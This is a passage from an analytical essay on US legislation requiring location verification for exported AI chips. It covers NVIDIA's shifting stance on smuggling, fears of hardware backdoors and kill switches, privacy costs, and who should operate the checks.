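Supporters argue that the bill would expose smuggling and also help honest exporters. The hope stated in the July 2025 draft is that better checks will allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with larger and faster shipments to trusted partners. Under the draft, Commerce would have to consider quicker licensing for chips with stronger mechanisms. But an owner would accept the check now with no guarantee that Commerce would grant any benefit later, and BIS's November rules made exports to South-East Asia harder.

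The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations have also asked for the technology to be validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale until somebody deploys it. It adds that prototypes already run on NVIDIA's H100 chips and that chips already transmit readings such as temperature and power use.

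It is hard to call the whole bill infeasible, because an exporter could comply through audits, which need no new technology. It is also hard to call a ping test infeasible when the chips' owner cooperates. The objection is stronger if it means that nobody has shown that such a test works against an owner who is trying to defeat it. CSIS noted that the bill did not specify how to verify location if somebody had compromised the chip's protected environment, or what would happen to owners who faked the signal. The TEE.fail attack on server processors makes the first gap a practical concern. A staged introduction could begin with cooperative owners while testers tried to break the system.

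Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said NVIDIA never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

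This is one lawmaker's memory of private conversations, and the lawmaker wants the bill to pass. But the private remark is not very surprising, because it goes only somewhat further than a statement the Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributes to NVIDIA, that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". The remark is also narrowly compatible with the association's position, because the association represents smaller companies that may find the work harder.

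Foster did not ask why NVIDIA had not adopted tracking voluntarily. One plausible reason is that the first company to adopt it could lose customers who dislike tracking to its rivals. Under a law that covered every American chip maker, those customers couldn't avoid tracking by switching to another American company. Camera makers had less to fear from going first, since photographers who didn't want signatures could leave the feature off.

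### NVIDIA changes its position

In May 2025, the month the bill appeared, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling NVIDIA's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. As late as October 2026, the company described the diversion that governments and journalists had found as "a drop in the bucket" next to China's own computing capacity. On 3 December, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained NVIDIA had complied with export controls.

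Three days before the hearing, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a previously optional tool. More than 100,000 chips use it, and NVIDIA now describes it as a way for customers to prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the wider overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. In his written statement to the Senate, Huang says that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asks for a partnership with government, but does not mention the Chip Security Act.

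Deployment on 100,000 chips is fair evidence that reporting works on a large scale when owners cooperate. It is less clear how well the new requirement will work when they don't. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, while C4ADS found that some restricted chips reached China through university purchases. And since NVIDIA imposed the requirement voluntarily, it could relax it if Congress lost interest.

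Banks reminded Huang at the hearing that NVIDIA had lobbied in 2025 to remove a related export bill from that year's defence package. He said the company had spent $5 million opposing the bill and now supported it. A change of position made under this much political pressure is a weak basis for a system that has to last as long as the chips do.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Foreign owners have reason to worry about backdoors as well as paperwork. A backdoor is a hidden way for somebody other than a chip's owner to access or control it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 contained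 a backdoor. NVIDIA denied the allegation and in August stated that its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, arguing that adding them would help hackers.

NVIDIA's denial may well be true, but a chip's owner can't practically confirm it, because nobody can yet reliably scan a finished chip for hidden circuits. The same uncertainty makes the accusation easy to make. China is building up its own chip industry, which gains if Chinese companies distrust American chips, so the accusation could serve a commercial purpose whether or not the regulator believed it.

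It is hard to tell from NVIDIA's sales figures how much suspicion of backdoors has reduced its sales in China, because American export controls and Beijing's own policies reduce them too. According to Faisal, NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. Beijing also denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

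A circuit that only answers a ping test cannot switch a chip off, but a foreign owner who accepts location checks because of the clause in the current bill can't be sure that the next Congress will keep the same limits. Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. If the authority refused to renew the licence, the effect on the owner would be close to that of a kill switch.

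Even a small fear of this kind can cost more than running the checks. If a ping system costs $1 million and covers 100,000 chips, that is $10 per chip. Suppose a foreign buyer thinks there is a 2% chance that a political dispute will leave a $30,000 chip unusable while it is still worth its full price. The buyer's expected loss is $600 per chip, not counting interrupted business. NVIDIA might have to lower its price by that much to keep the customer, or lose the sale to a company such as Huawei. CSIS says more generally that a badly calibrated law could erode the trust that American dominance in chips depends on.

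The July 2025 draft partly addresses this. Commerce would have to assess each year how foreign AI chips compete with American ones. If it found a problem, it could extend export controls to chips made abroad, using a foreign direct product rule. If that failed and enough foreign chips were undermining the Act's goals, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice. American chip makers would therefore have a reason to argue that foreign competition was hurting them, whether or not tracking was the cause.

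Buyers of signing cameras have no close equivalent of this fear. If Nikon cancels a certificate, the photographer can still take pictures, but nobody can check where the pictures came from.

### Privacy for photographers and for data centres

A signed photograph can endanger the person who took it. A government that learned which phone filmed a massacre could look for the owner, so Apple and Google both hide which phone took a picture. C2PA also made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, but this lets forged pictures through.

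A regulator can't give chip owners the same anonymity, but a chip's location is usually much less sensitive than a photographer's identity. A large data centre is hard to hide, and Voltgrid News reports CSET's estimate that ping tests can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. The exceptions are sites whose existence is secret, such as some military laboratories.

Along with the location, Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA readings such as power use, which may be more revealing. Software can sometimes recognise AI training from these readings, and a cloud company might not want NVIDIA, which also sells to its competitors, to be able to work out what its customers are doing. A ping test needs none of these readings, so a law that required only the test would avoid most of the problem.

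Remote rental makes surveillance harder to limit. A chip can stay in an approved building in Singapore while a company in China uses it over the internet, and a ping test would not detect this. BIS's November rules are meant to prevent such remote use. Enforcing them requires cloud companies to collect information about their customers to find out who is renting the chips. That can affect ordinary researchers and businesses that never own a chip, much as a camera's record can affect a photographer.

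### Who should run the checks?

CSET proposes an independent operator so that NVIDIA wouldn't both sell the chips and decide whether they are in the right place. If chip makers could choose which operator to pay, they might favour the most lenient one, as companies sometimes do with auditors. BIS could avoid this by assigning the operator itself and funding it with a fixed fee on each exported chip. The operator could also receive only the data the ping test needs, and the owner could keep the other readings.

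This would do less to reassure a foreign owner, because BIS would certify the operator and receive the results. An owner in Malaysia who distrusts the American government has little reason to trust an organisation that depends on that government for work. Adding an operator from the owner's country, with its own landmark servers, would let both governments see the results, but it would not remove a backdoor from the chip.

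Open designs address the fear of hidden functions more directly. Owners can read the Fleet Intelligence agent's published code to see what it collects, but they can't learn anything about the chip's circuits from it. If the hardware design were open too, as Petrie and colleagues want for flexHEG, outsiders could look for mistakes before anyone built it, and each government could judge whether the design included an off-switch. They would still need to know that the factory had built the design they examined.

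Two governments with an agreement could share that task. Each could pick finished devices at random from the same batch and take them apart in its own laboratory, while the rest went into service. A small, separate monitoring device, like those Baker and colleagues suggest for the cables between chips, would be much easier to examine this way than an AI chip.

An agreement would also change what the owner wants. Under an export control, a foreign data centre carries the mechanism to satisfy the American government. Under an agreement that limits both sides, a government that keeps to its limit wants its rival to believe it, because the rival may otherwise abandon its own limit. Like a photojournalist, that government wants a mechanism that is hard to fool. A government that intends to cheat, like a forger, wants one that looks convincing but has a flaw only it knows about. Each side would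 therefore want its own engineers to help choose the design and test it before either government relied on it.
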